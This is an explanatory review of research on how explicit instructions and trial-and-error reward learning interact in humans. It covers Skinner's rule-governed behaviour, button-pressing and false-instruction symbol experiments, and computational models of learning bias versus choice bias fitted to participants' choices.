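# Instructions and trial-and-error learning in humans: how explicit rules interact with reinforcement learning

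## What is learning from instructions, and what is learning by trial and error?

People learn what to do from other people's words and from the results of their own actions. An instruction is a statement from another person about what to do or which actions are rewarded. Advice is an instruction the learner is free to refuse. Reinforcement learning is learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them, whether the learner is a person, an animal or a machine. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists study both, and they learn most about how the two interact when instructions and rewards point to different actions.

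The London Underground map can guide passengers' choices as advice does, though it is a diagram rather than a verbal instruction. It enlarges the centre, shrinks the suburbs and straightens the lines, so a route that looks short on the map can take longer than one that looks roundabout. Guo (2010), in *Mind the Map!*, compared how map length and actual travel time affected route choice on 18,894 trips from passenger surveys between 1998 and 2005. Both effects were small: an extra 10% of length on the map lowered the probability that a passenger would take a route by about 0.4%, and an extra 10% of time on the train lowered it by about 0.2%. Among people who rode at least five days a week, and so had plenty of chances to learn how long their journeys took, the map still had 1.69 times the influence of travel time. Guo concludes that passengers often trust the map over their own experience,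 though some may just prefer a route that is easy to follow.

In February 2014 a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, forcing many commuters to find another way to work. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records from before and after the strike to follow commuters who had previously made exactly the same journey every working morning. A week after the strike ended, the share using a different journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had changed route during the strike than among those who had not. Some of those who changed route may have had other reasons for doing so. Comparing people by whether their usual station had closed gives a gap of 2.6 points, which is probably too low because it counts commuters whose connecting station closed as unaffected.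 Lasting changes were more common where the Tube map distorts distances more. Some commuters seem to have been using a worse route until a couple of days of experimenting showed them a better one.

### Skinner's distinction

In a 1966 essay, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner distinguished contingency-shaped from rule-governed behaviour, terms that much of the literature still uses. The essay became a chapter of his 1969 book *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). Skinner wanted to explain behaviour by its observable causes, above all its consequences, and used "contingencies of reinforcement" to mean the relations between a situation, an action and what follows from the action. Behaviour is contingency-shaped when its own consequences have formed it directly, and rule-governed when a stated rule, such as a maxim, a law or an instruction, controls it.

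In one of the essay's examples, a blacksmith learns to work the bellows by watching how the strokes affect the fire. Full strokes work best, with a quick opening and a slow, steady closing. Blacksmiths' apprentices once had a rhyme that described these strokes, and an apprentice who recites it can pump properly without ever seeing the coals.

Skinner thought that the smith and the apprentice were doing different things, even though they may look alike to an onlooker. The abstract of the 1984 reprint of *An operant analysis of problem solving* (Skinner, 1984) gives the reason: "different controlling variables are involved". The smith's strokes depend on the fire, while the apprentice's depend on the rhyme and on whatever makes apprentices do as they are told. If damp coal calls for a different stroke, the smith will adjust, but the apprentice will go on as before. Skinner applied the same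 distinction to laboratory experiments. Experimenters often save time by telling people how the equipment works, and those people may then behave much as they would have after long practice. But a drug, for instance, may not change the instructed behaviour in the same way as the practised behaviour.

Rules and rewards also differ in how they motivate people. Rewards shape an action and make it more likely, whereas a rule only describes the action and gives nobody a reason to perform it. Skinner argued that people take advice because acting on similar words has led to good results before, and obey commands because the person commanding has arranged consequences, usually unpleasant ones, for those who don't. On this view, rule-following is itself a product of reinforcement, but of an older and much broader history than the one attached to the action at hand. If this is right, a few bad results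 from one piece of advice are weighed against years of good results from listening to people.

One kind of control can also turn into the other. Someone who stops putting off work because of a proverb may later keep working promptly because the work now gets done in time, with no visible change in their behaviour.

Skinner argued for the distinction with examples rather than experiments. But the distinction needs experimental evidence, because the only way to find out which of two causes controls a behaviour is to change one and see whether the behaviour changes.

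### A model of trial-and-error learning

In today's standard model of trial-and-error learning, learning comes from the gap between what the learner expected and what happened. Skinner distrusted explanations that attribute expectations to the learner, and called expectancy a "gratuitous and dangerous assumption" where an observer has seen only a history of reinforcement. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the model's origins to Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats, which learned by repeating actions that had led to good results, and to a later finding by Leon Kamin. Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue together with the first. The rats learned nothing new about the second cue, although the outcome followed it every time. A learner who already expects a reward learns nothing from it, and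 the Rescorla-Wagner model put that idea into an equation in the 1970s.

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain the model with two slot machines. One pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%, and the player doesn't know which is which. For each machine the player keeps a learned value, written Q, which is a running estimate of how much reward the machine brings. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. After each play the model takes the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected, and adds a fraction of it to the learned value. That fraction is the learning rate, written α, and it lies between 0 and 1:

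new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

A player with a learning rate of 0.2 has a learned value of 0.5 for a machine. If the player wins, the prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A fifth of that is 0.1, so the learned value rises to 0.6. If the player then loses the next play, the prediction error is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. A fifth of that is −0.12, so the value falls to 0.48.

One win and one loss have left the value slightly below where it started, because recent outcomes count more than older ones. Had the loss come first, the value would have ended at 0.52. At this learning rate, the latest outcome makes up 20% of the learned value, the one before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. A higher learning rate makes the player quicker to notice a change but more easily misled by a run of luck.

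The learned values then have to produce a choice. A player who always took the machine with the higher value could get stuck: after an unlucky start on the good machine, the player might never go back to it, and so never find out. The usual choice formula, the softmax rule, makes the better-looking option more likely without making it certain. Its one setting is a temperature, T, which sets how random the choices are:

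probability of choosing A = exp(Q_A / T) / [exp(Q_A / T) + exp(Q_B / T)]

Suppose the learned values are 0.6 and 0.4 and the temperature is 0.2. Dividing each value by the temperature gives 3 and 2. The exponentials of those numbers are about 20.1 and 7.4, and 20.1 divided by their sum is 0.73, so the player picks the better option 73% of the time. With the same values, the player would pick it 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, which is close to chance, and 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.05. Wilson and Collins write the formula with an inverse temperature, which is multiplied by the values instead of dividing them, so a temperature of 0.2 is an inverse temperature of 5.

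Researchers fit this model to a person's choices by finding the learning rate and temperature that make those choices most probable. The model has many versions. For example, *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* (Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill, 2018) uses one that starts every value at 0.5 and has separate learning rates for wins and losses.

Neither equation has a term for what the player has been told. The simplest way to add an instruction would be to change the starting value, so that if the player is told a machine is good, its Q begins at 0.9 instead of 0.5. But the starting value's influence shrinks with each play of that machine. With a learning rate of 0.2, only about 11% of it remains after ten plays. If instructions worked only this way, people would recover from bad ones quickly.

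### Brain systems, habits and goals

Neuroscientists have tied parts of this model to parts of the brain. The striatum, a deep structure central to learning from reward, receives the chemical messenger dopamine from cells in the midbrain. Dudhabhate and Costa describe recordings from monkeys in which most of these dopamine cells fired more at an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not react to a fully expected reward. This is the pattern of a prediction error, and the usual account is that dopamine carries the error to the striatum, which adjusts the learned values. The prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, holds rules and goals in mind. Tardiff and colleagues review evidence that it stores instructions and influences how the striatum learns from feedback. However, the roles of these brain systems are not so distinct. Fregni,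 Wolfensteller and Ruge (2024), in *Initial learning in the brain*, scanned 80 people who were learning which finger to press for each of four pictures, and could identify the individual rules from prefrontal activity whether people had learned them from instructions or by trial and error. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards.

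A learned action can be habitual or goal-directed. A habit is a response that a situation triggers regardless of what its outcome is now worth. Goal-directed control means choosing an action because of the outcome one expects from it and what that outcome is worth now. This distinction is separate from how the person learned the action, since a person can follow an old instruction out of habit or use experience to plan. Experimenters can distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by making an outcome worthless and seeing whether people still work for it.

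Habits may also have their own teaching signal. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* identified dopamine activity at the rear of the mouse striatum that strengthened whatever action the animal kept repeating after a given sound, regardless of reward. This signal could not support reward-guided learning by itself, but it stabilised associations that the reward system had helped to form.

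### What each way of learning costs

Instruction is faster and safer than trial and error. Someone guessing which of four fingers goes with a picture has a one-in-four chance of being right the first time, while someone told the answer can act on it at once. Ruge and Wolfensteller (2014), in *Distinct fronto-striatal couplings reveal the double-faced nature of response–outcome relations*, point out that only humans can use explicit instructions to cut trial and error short, and that doing so spares them attempts that might do harm.

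Instruction can also teach people things they would never learn from their own experience. Few drivers wear a seat belt because one once saved them in a crash, and lung cancer develops too late for people to learn to avoid smoking that way. In both cases, people can instead follow a rule based on records of what happened to others. A rule can also correct a false belief drawn from experience, as when a gambler thinks a tie is lucky because he won while wearing it.

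An instruction can be wrong from the start or become outdated. When circumstances change and rules do not, rules "may be troublesome rather than helpful", according to the text from the B. F. Skinner Foundation. Even a correct rule leaves things out, and some skills cannot be put into words at all. Skinner's example is the old family doctor, who became a skilled diagnostician over years of cases but could not always turn that skill into rules for younger colleagues.

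Trial and error has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. With the two slot machines, a beginner picks the bad one about half the time, and each of those plays yields 0.6 fewer wins on average. Even after the learned values have settled near 0.8 and 0.2, a player with a temperature of 0.2 still picks the bad machine on about one play in twenty. A truthful tip from a previous player would have prevented nearly all of these losses. But learned values adjust when the machines change, while the tip stays the same. If the good machine's payout rate drops overnight from 80% to 20%, ten more plays on it with a learning rate of 0.2 bring its learned value down, on average, from 0.8 to about 0.26, without anyone having to announce the change.

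People learn from experience only about the options they try, though, and instructions influence which ones those are. Commuters who trusted the map didn't take the quicker route, so they had no prediction error to correct the map until a strike made them change routes. Laboratory studies of false instructions, such as Doll, Jacobs and colleagues' *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, set a harder test, because even people who follow the instruction keep seeing evidence that it is wrong.

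## Do people keep following an instruction after rewards show it is wrong?

Many people keep following the instruction, at least for as long as an experiment lasts. On average, they follow it less as the evidence against it builds up, but the change is slow, and they often don't fully switch to the better option. Psychologists encountered this in the 1960s, when they gave people the kinds of tasks that had worked well with animals.

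### Button-pressing experiments

Behaviour analysts, psychologists in Skinner's tradition, study schedules of reinforcement, the rules by which responses earn rewards. On a fixed-interval schedule, a response earns nothing until a set time has passed since the last reward. Animals of many species pause after each reward on this schedule, then respond faster and faster as the next one comes due. But people often press a button quickly and steadily the whole time, as Shimoff and Matthews (1980) point out in *Instructional Influence on Human Performance*. People can also fail to adjust when a schedule changes. In a 1969 experiment by Weiner, people first earned a reward for every 40th press. Then the rule changed, so that a single press was enough once an interval had passed. People kept pressing as fast as before, at intervals ranging from ten seconds to ten minutes.

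Shimoff and Matthews doubted that this was a basic difference between humans and other animals. They suspected it came from how experimenters teach the response. Experimenters usually teach an animal by shaping, rewarding closer and closer approximations to the response, but simply tell a person to press the button. In 1977 Shimoff, Matthews and two colleagues tested this idea on pairs of participants. One member of each pair earned points according to the number of presses, so pressing faster earned more. Whenever that person earned a point, the partner's next press earned one too, so the partner got points just as often but gained nothing by pressing faster. When the experimenters had shaped the pressing, the first person pressed considerably faster than the partner. When they had only demonstrated the press, without speaking, there was no systematic difference between the two.

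In experiments from 1980, students pressed a telegraph key to earn points worth one cent each. The experimenters trained six students by shaping, which means rewarding closer and closer approximations of the key press. Another eight read the instruction "You must press slowly; pressing too rapidly will not work" and watched a short demonstration. The instruction was true at first, because a press could earn a point only if at least four seconds had passed since the previous one. Presses that met this requirement had a one-in-four chance of earning a point. Partway through a later session, the experimenters cut the required pause to one second. A student who still pressed every four seconds would keep earning a little under 4 cents a minute, while one who pressed about once a second could earn roughly 15.

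Four of the six students whose presses had been shaped sped up substantially within ten minutes. Of the eight who had read the instruction, three took longer than the shaped students to speed up, and five still hadn't by the end of the experiment. In a similar experiment with 21 students, speeding up earned hardly any extra money, but six of the 11 shaped students and four of the ten instructed students still did it. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions, since chance could easily produce a difference like four out of six versus three out of eight.

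An instruction can also keep people from finding out that it is wrong. Galizio suggested in 1979 that people who follow an instruction to press fast never wait long enough between presses to discover that slower pressing is rewarded. People who press slowly can get stuck in the same way, because their presses are still rewarded as before. Shimoff and Matthews concluded that people can fail to adjust even after they have encountered the new payoffs, but will probably adjust eventually. People may never adjust if following the instruction keeps them away from the new payoffs, as the Tube map did with some London commuters.

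In *Instructions, Multiple Schedules, and Extinction*, Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986) gave 55 college students two 32-minute sessions in which presses could earn rewards, then a third in which none did, a change nobody could miss. The first two sessions alternated between two schedules. On one, every 18th press earned a reward, so pressing fast earned more. On the other, a press earned a reward only if the student had waited six seconds since the last press, so pressing slowly earned more. The experimenters told some students to press fast, some to press slowly and some to do both, and told the rest nothing about speed.

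Some students pressed fast on one schedule and slowly on the other, as if the rewards controlled their pressing. When the rewards stopped, the only students who adjusted were those whose two speeds could not have come from the experimenters' instructions. Students who may have been following the instructions kept pressing much as before. The two groups had behaved alike until then, as Skinner's blacksmith and apprentice would have.

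Behaviour analysts explain these results with Skinner's idea that people follow rules because they were rewarded for doing so in the past. A cent per point has to outweigh years of approval from parents, teachers and employers for following instructions. Shimoff and Matthews, writing for the US Army, add that instructions are often useful because people follow them even when the immediate rewards for doing so are small. The army, for example, needs soldiers to follow protocol even though it does little for them.

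If this explanation is right, people should follow a bad instruction less when nobody is watching. *The rule-based insensitivity effect* (Kissi, Harte and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that they do. But the explanation is hard to refute, because when people follow a bad instruction alone, a behaviour analyst can still attribute it to approval they received in the past.

Kissi and colleagues searched 1,464 records for studies in which a rule was correct at first but later became wrong, and found 21 that met their criteria. In one, participants saw a row of three symbols and had to pick one of three other rows. At first the most similar row earned points, and later the least similar row did. At the start, some participants read how to earn points, while others had to find out for themselves.

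Eleven of the studies had a comparison group without instructions, and in all eleven the instructed participants stuck more closely to the old behaviour. In the six studies with enough data to estimate the size of the effect (377 participants), the groups differed by 0.76 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.12). If the scores follow a bell curve, more than three-quarters of the uninstructed participants adapted better than the average instructed participant.

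Kissi and colleagues still call the evidence preliminary. All eleven studies reported positive results, which is suspicious because journals tend to publish positive findings over negative ones. Kissi and colleagues also used a generous standard, counting a participant as following the old rule after only a few trials in line with it. Few people stuck to the rule consistently. None of the eleven studies checked what the uninstructed participants were telling themselves.

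That last problem matters because people who are given no rule often make one up. Shimoff, Matthews and Catania (1986), in *Human Operant Performance*, studied students whose pressing seemed to follow the payoffs. When payoffs depended on timing rather than the number of presses, two students pressed slowly, as an animal would. But when the experimenters withheld points for the first few presses of a period, these students pressed fast during that period, which animals usually don't do on such schedules. The students may have been using the early presses to work out which rule applied. If uninstructed people follow their own rules, comparing them with instructed people shows how following someone else's rule differs from following one's own, but it shows much less about how either differs from learning by reward alone.

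### A false statement about one symbol

In most of these studies, the instruction was right at first, so people had already seen it work. That may make it harder to give up. Kissi and colleagues cite evidence that people cling less to an instruction that was inaccurate from the start. In some of the studies, following the instruction also kept people from seeing the evidence against it. Doll and colleagues avoided both problems with a task in which the instruction was false from the first trial and anyone who followed it would see it fail.

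They adapted the probabilistic selection task, in which people learn by feedback which of two symbols wins more often. The standard version has three pairs, AB, CD and EF, according to the research programme Science of Behavior Change (2017). A wins 80% of the time and B 20%, C wins 70% and D 30%, and E wins 60% and F 40%. Each pair comes up many times during training, and participants see after each choice whether it was correct. A test phase then pairs the symbols in new combinations, such as A with F.

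Doll and colleagues falsely told participants that a particular symbol was the most likely to win, or that it was the least likely. The participants then chose between symbols and saw the results, but they kept following the statement despite this experience. The software company Millisecond distributes a version of the task in which the false statement is about symbol F. F wins 40% of the time, the fourth-highest rate of the six symbols.

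False praise of a symbol is a better test than false criticism of whether people hold on to an instruction against evidence they have seen. Someone who believes that a symbol is the best will keep choosing it and repeatedly see it lose, whereas someone who believes that it is the worst will avoid it and may rarely see it win.

That evidence builds up quickly. *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* used a later version of the task, with four pairs of symbols and a false statement about F, which wins 30% of the time while its partner E wins 80%. If a participant chooses F ten times and wins three times, that result is about 340 times as likely if F wins 30% of the time as it would be if F were as good as E. The experimenters told participants that no symbol was right every time, so anyone could excuse a single loss as bad luck,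 but seven losses in ten choices are harder to excuse.

Tardiff and colleagues repeated the experiment with false praise and analysed the choices of 103 people. About two-thirds of them also received weak electrical brain stimulation, which had no overall effect on how often they followed the false statement. The symbols were Japanese characters, and the computer randomly assigned their roles for each person, so the look of a character could not explain the results. Before training, each symbol appeared alone for five seconds. D appeared with the message "This symbol has the best chance of being correct."

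D was in fact the worse symbol in its pair. E and F had the same win rates as C and D, but the experimenters said nothing about them. The E and F pair therefore served as a comparison within each participant, because participants' own rules could affect either pair but only C and D came with a false statement. Training had four blocks of 60 trials, so participants saw each pair 80 times. The test phase presented all 15 possible pairs six times each, without feedback.

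Tardiff and colleagues report their results as odds. Converted into percentages, they show how often a typical participant chose the symbol with the higher win rate:

| Choice | Phase | Better symbol chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | Training | 83% |
| E over F | Training | 66% |
| C over D (the falsely praised symbol) | Training | 43% |
| A or C over F | Test | 79% |
| A or E over D (the falsely praised symbol) | Test | 53% |

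Across training, people did worse than chance on the pair with the false statement but fairly well on an equally difficult pair. They did learn, though, as the odds of choosing C, the better symbol, rose in every block. A typical participant chose it about 36% of the time in the first block and about 49% in the last. By then people had more or less lost their preference for the falsely praised symbol but had not learned to prefer C.

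The clearest result came from test trials that paired D with F. The two symbols had won equally often, so someone who had learned only from feedback would have no reason to prefer either. The odds of choosing D were 4.86 to one, so a typical participant chose it about 83% of the time. The instruction, a single sentence shown for five seconds before training, still had a large effect after 240 trials of feedback.

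### Could something else explain the results?

Perhaps people explore too little to find out that the instruction is wrong, as happens in some tasks. *The road not taken* describes an experiment in which Harris and colleagues gave people two equally good options but presented one more often at the start, which made people believe it was better. When both options won 75% of the time, people tended to settle on their favourite too early, and the false belief lasted to the end of the task. When both won only 25% of the time, people tried them about equally often and corrected their mistake.

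Too little exploration could well explain why some of the button-pressers never changed speed, but it is a poor explanation for the symbol task. The falsely praised symbol lost more often than it won, and losing kept Harris and colleagues' participants searching. Tardiff and colleagues' participants also had plenty of experience with both symbols, choosing C on 43% of 80 trials (about 35 times) and D about 45 times.

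Tardiff and colleagues recruited 126 people and excluded 23, which could also have distorted the results. To be included, participants had to respond on at least 90% of the training trials. In at least one block after the first, they also had to choose A over B at least 60% of the time and E over F at least half the time. None of these criteria involved choices between C and D, so the researchers did not select people for following the false statement. If anything, they kept the people who learned best from feedback.

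The exclusion rules might have widened the gap between the two equal pairs. Removing people who scored badly on E and F raises the average for that pair, and removing people who happened to like F makes D look more popular when the two are paired at test. The effect is probably small, because people only had to choose E half the time in a single block to be included. It also can't explain why people chose C less than half the time.

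The possibility that participants wanted to please the experimenter is harder to rule out. Tardiff and colleagues paid everyone $20 whatever they chose, so following the false statement lost them no money. Shimoff and Matthews' students lost a cent for each point they missed, which gave them a small reason to disobey. Only seven of the 21 studies in Kissi and colleagues' review reported whether the experimenter was in the room. In five of those, including the one by Hayes and colleagues, the experimenter was absent. People will therefore follow an outdated rule without the experimenter in the room, but they may still expect the experimenter to look at their results afterwards.

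At test, however, choices clearly depended on the other symbol's record as well. A typical participant chose D about 83% of the time against F but only 47% against A or E, whereas someone who only wanted to please the experimenter would choose D whatever the alternative. Because these figures are averages, a minority could still have followed the statement every time.

Participants may also have trusted the experimenter, and neither Doll and colleagues' design nor Tardiff and colleagues' rules this out. Experimenters usually know how their tasks work, and a participant has little reason to expect a lie. Someone who trusts the statement enough can attribute even a long run of losses to bad luck. People who start out trusting a statement should lose confidence in it gradually, which fits the gradual improvement over training, but other explanations fit that improvement equally well.

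But people don't always act on what they believe about the rewards. In another of their 1980 experiments, Shimoff and Matthews asked students to write down their guesses about what earned points. Students usually guessed correctly before they changed their pressing to match, but they often guessed correctly and kept pressing in the old way. This is only indirect evidence about false instructions, because the guesses were the students' own. Still, a mistaken belief about what earned points can't explain why students who guessed correctly didn't change.

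## Does an instruction change what people learn, or only what they choose?

A person who keeps choosing a symbol that mostly loses may have come to value it too highly, or may have learned how bad it is and choose it anyway. The learning-bias account holds that an instruction distorts the learned value by changing how much each outcome counts. The choice-bias account holds that people learn the value correctly and the instruction affects only their choices. If the choice-bias account is right, people would only have to stop trusting the instruction to choose better, while a distorted value would have to be relearned. Early studies favoured learning bias and a later one favoured choice bias. The evidence now slightly favours choice bias.

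### Two neural network models

A neural network model of the brain is a computer simulation in which simple connected units stand for groups of brain cells. In 2009 Doll and colleagues built two such models to show how a false instruction might override rewards. In both, a striatum learns gradually from rewards, while a prefrontal cortex and a hippocampus, which stores memories of single events, hold the instruction. The models differ in where the instruction acts.

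In the mistraining network, the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus influence the striatum while it is learning. A win from the symbol the instruction recommends changes the striatum more than it should, and a loss changes it less than it should. By the end of training, the striatum itself favours the wrong symbol. In the override network, the striatum learns the true odds, but the instruction outweighs them at the last stage, when the network selects a response.

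Both networks reproduced people's persistent preference for the praised symbol, so that preference can't show which is right. One way to tell them apart would be to admit after training that the statement was false, then have people choose without further feedback. People should switch to the better symbol immediately if the override network is right, because their striatum learned the true odds during training, but they should still be drawn to the praised symbol if the mistraining network is right. Similarly, weakening the prefrontal cortex during the test should free people from the instruction only if the striatum learned correctly.

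Single outcomes during training can also help distinguish the two networks. In the mistraining network, a loss from the praised symbol discourages people less than a loss from any other symbol, whereas in the override network it lowers the symbol's learned value by the normal amount. Researchers can also use brain scans to check whether the striatum responds less to those losses.

In an article from Brown University (2011), Michael Frank, who worked on the networks, suggests that the bias that leads the brain to mistrain itself could be a by-product of efficient learning. Someone who believes a warning about high voltage doesn't need to test it, but the same readiness to believe does harm when the advice is that a certain slot machine pays off.

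Prentis, Tardiff and Thompson-Schill, in *Characterizing the mechanisms of instructed reinforcement learning with fMRI pattern-similarity analysis*, list another proposal, that the prefrontal cortex weakens learning signals without biasing them in either direction. People would then be slower to revise the value they first gave an option. Suppose someone starts with a value of 0.9 for an option that wins 30% of the time, and chooses it 45 times. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value falls to 0.3, on average. With a learning rate of 0.02, it is still about 0.54. Weaker learning can therefore explain why people prefer the worse option only if they also start with a high value for it or have a bias towards choosing it.

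### Four equations and an example

Brain simulations have too many parameters to fit to one person's choices, so researchers test these ideas with short equations. In this example, the recommended option wins 30% of the time and the other option wins 70%. A win again counts as 1 and a loss as 0.

The learning-bias model multiplies the learning rate by a factor, b, after the praised option wins and divides it by b after the option loses:

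after a win: new Q = old Q + (α × b) × (1 − old Q)

after a loss: new Q = old Q + (α ÷ b) × (0 − old Q)

With a base learning rate of 0.1 and a factor of 2, the rate is 0.2 for wins and 0.05 for losses. From a value of 0.5, a win raises the value to 0.6 but a loss lowers it only to 0.475. If the learner keeps choosing the option, its value settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

0.3 × (α × b) × (1 − Q) = 0.7 × (α ÷ b) × Q

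The base learning rate cancels out, which leaves Q = 0.3b² / (0.3b² + 0.7). With a factor of 1 there is no bias, and the value settles at the correct 0.3. With a factor of 2 it settles near 0.63, more than double the true value but still below the rival's 0.7, so the learner eventually comes to prefer the rival. With a factor of 3 it settles near 0.79, and the learner never abandons the praised option. The praised option's value settles above the rival's when the factor exceeds about 2.3.

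The full version of this model has separate learning rates and factors for wins and losses. With the temperature, that makes five settings to estimate for each person.

The fixed choice-bias model of Tardiff and colleagues leaves learning alone. It adds a bonus, ρ, to the praised option's value inside the softmax rule:

probability of choosing the praised option = exp((Q_praised + ρ) / T) / [exp((Q_praised + ρ) / T) + exp(Q_rival / T)]

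In the example, the learned value of the praised option settles at 0.3, which is correct. The learner prefers that option only if the bonus exceeds 0.4, the gap between the two options' learned values. With a bonus of zero, the model is the same as the standard one.

Doll and colleagues' Bayesian hypothesis-testing model also puts the bias in choice, but lets it shrink as evidence builds up. Its learner counts each option's wins and losses. The counts give an average, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how unsure the learner is about the option. The learner gives up the praised option only after becoming confident enough that it wins less than half the time:

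probability of choosing the praised option = exp((μ + φ × σ) / T) / [exp((μ + φ × σ) / T) + exp(0.5 / T)]

The setting φ is how much confidence the learner demands. Suppose φ is 2 and the counts start at one win and one loss. After three wins in ten choices, μ is 0.33 and σ is 0.13, so μ + φσ is 0.33 + 2 × 0.13 = 0.59 and the learner still prefers the praised option. After nine wins in 30 choices, the total is 0.47 and the learner has begun to prefer the rival. But the counts fade after every trial. If they fade so fast that they never hold more than about ten outcomes, σ never shrinks enough and the learner never switches to the rival.

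Biele, Rieskamp and Gonzalez proposed the fourth model, the outcome bonus, in 2009. It adds a bonus to whatever the recommended option pays, as if following advice were rewarding in itself:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + bonus − old Q)

With a bonus of 0.5, a win counts as 1.5 and a loss as 0.5. The value settles at 0.3 plus the bonus, so here too the learner keeps preferring the praised option only if the bonus exceeds 0.4. To compare tasks with different stakes, the researchers express the bonus as a multiple of the average payoff from choosing at random.

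With a temperature of 0.2 and a correct value of 0.7 for the rival, long experience leads to these results:

| Model | Learned value of the praised option | How often the learner chooses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bias | 0.30 | 12% |
| Learning bias, factor of 2 | 0.63 | 42% |
| Learning bias, factor of 3 | 0.79 | 62% |
| Fixed choice bias, bonus of 0.3 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Fixed choice bias, bonus of 0.5 | 0.30 | 62% |
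| Outcome bonus of 0.5 | 0.80 | 62% |

Three of these learners choose the praised option 62% of the time, although one values it at 0.30 and the other two at about 0.80. We therefore can't tell what people have learned about an option from how often they choose it after long experience.

The outcome bonus and the fixed choice bias are even harder to tell apart. Subtracting the bonus from the outcome-bonus learner's value for the recommended option at every step leaves a number that follows the standard learning rule exactly. An outcome-bonus learner therefore makes the same choices as a choice-bias learner with the same bonus whose starting value for that option was lower by the amount of the bonus. If both learners start with the same values, their choices can differ only early on, while those starting values still matter.

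### Evidence for the outcome bonus

This limits what studies of advice can show. *Is advice treated the same way as evidence in a learning task* (Gonzalez, 2011) summarises the two experiments from 2009, in which some people received good or bad advice before choosing repeatedly among several options. The outcome-bonus model described their choices better than a model without advice and four other models of advice, one of them Bayesian. It also correctly predicted that people would follow the advice at first, then explore, then return to the recommended option.

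People's return to the recommended option counts against a simple choice bonus, which should have its strongest effect at the start, before people have learned anything, whereas an outcome bonus takes time to build up. But people also have a good reason to return if the advice was right, as it was for some participants.

Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011), in *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, made the effect of advice easier to isolate. Each of 21 people chose 168 times from four decks of cards, two identical good ones and two identical bad ones. Before starting, they received a recommendation from someone who had already done the task and whose pay depended partly on the recipient's performance. People chose the recommended deck 41.5% of the time and its identical twin 21.5% of the time, and the preference lasted throughout the experiment.

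A high starting value could not explain such a lasting preference, because its influence fades. After a penalty for its extra setting, the outcome-bonus model made the data about 40 times as likely as a model in which people ignored the advice. A model with both an outcome bonus and a high starting value did about equally well, and ranked first under a milder penalty. Biele and colleagues also tried bonuses that grew after good advice and shrank after bad advice, and bonuses that applied only to gains or only to losses. None of these explained the data better overall than a constant bonus on every outcome.

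However, none of the 2011 models added a bonus at the moment of choice. Biele and colleagues cite earlier behavioural work as evidence against an effect on choice, but their own best model doesn't settle the question, because a model with a starting value and an outcome bonus makes the same choices as one with a choice bonus and a different starting value. The study is good evidence that advice has a lasting effect, but its behavioural data can't show whether the effect is on values or on choices. It also provides little evidence about how people recover from bad advice, since only five of the 21 people received any.

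### Why the model comparisons disagree

A model with more settings has more ways to fit a person's choices, so researchers penalise each setting when they compare models. A common score, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), adds two points per setting to a measure of how badly the model fits, so lower scores are better.

Doll and colleagues (2009) fitted several models to people's choices in the symbol task, and the learning-bias model, the counterpart of the mistraining network, fit best. Doll, Hutchison and Frank (2011) reached the same conclusion in *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias*. They also found that variants of genes involved in striatal dopamine predicted how strongly the instruction increased learning from some outcomes and reduced it from others, as one would expect if the instruction acts on learning in the striatum.

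But Tardiff and colleagues point out that the support for learning bias came from the test phase. In the training phase of both studies, the best model was the standard one with no bias, even though the instruction clearly affected what people chose.

The rival choice-bias model in these comparisons was the Bayesian one, which was badly suited to the test phase. Its equation compares the praised symbol with a fixed 0.5 instead of with the other symbol in the pair, so it predicts that people will choose the praised symbol as often against the best symbol as against the worst. This matters less during training, when the praised symbol is always paired with the same symbol. At test it is paired with all the others, and people's choices do depend on the pairing.

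The Bayesian and standard models also aren't nested, meaning that neither is a special case of the other. They differ in how they learn as well as in whether they have a bias, so if the Bayesian model does worse in a comparison, the cause could be its way of learning, and the idea of a choice bias could still be right. The fixed choice-bias model avoids this problem because it becomes the standard model when the bonus is zero, so any improvement in fit must come from the bonus. The learning-bias model is also nested, because it becomes the standard model when its factors are 1.

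Tardiff and colleagues fitted all four models to their 103 participants:

| Model | Settings per person | AIC, training | AIC, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bias | 3 | 27,706 | 10,129 |
| Learning bias | 5 | 27,626 | 9,756 |
| Bayesian hypothesis testing | 4 | 27,630 | 10,321 |
| Fixed choice bias | 4 | 27,392 | 9,433 |

The model with a fixed choice bias scored better than the learning-bias model in both phases. Its lead in training was 234 points, but 206 of those come from the penalty on the learning-bias model for having one more parameter per person (two points for each of 103 people). Only 28 points come from a better fit. At test the lead was 322 points, of which 116 come from a better fit.

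A learning-bias model with a single factor for wins and losses, like the one in the worked example, would avoid the extra penalty. It couldn't fit better than the two-factor version, so it would still trail the choice-bias model by at least 28 points in training and 116 at test. If it fitted almost as well, the training data would barely separate the two accounts. The evidence for choice bias is therefore much stronger at test.

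A total score can also hide differences between people, so Tardiff and colleagues estimated what share of people each model describes best. In training, the shares were 40% for the fixed choice bias, 36% for the Bayesian model, 24% for no bias and less than 1% for learning bias. At test, the share for the fixed choice bias was 82%. These estimates use the AIC scores, so they include the same penalty. To choose between the two choice-bias models in training, the researchers checked how well each person's bias setting predicted how often that person chose the better symbol in the praised pair. The correlation was −0.66 for the fixed choice bias and −0.23 for the Bayesian model.

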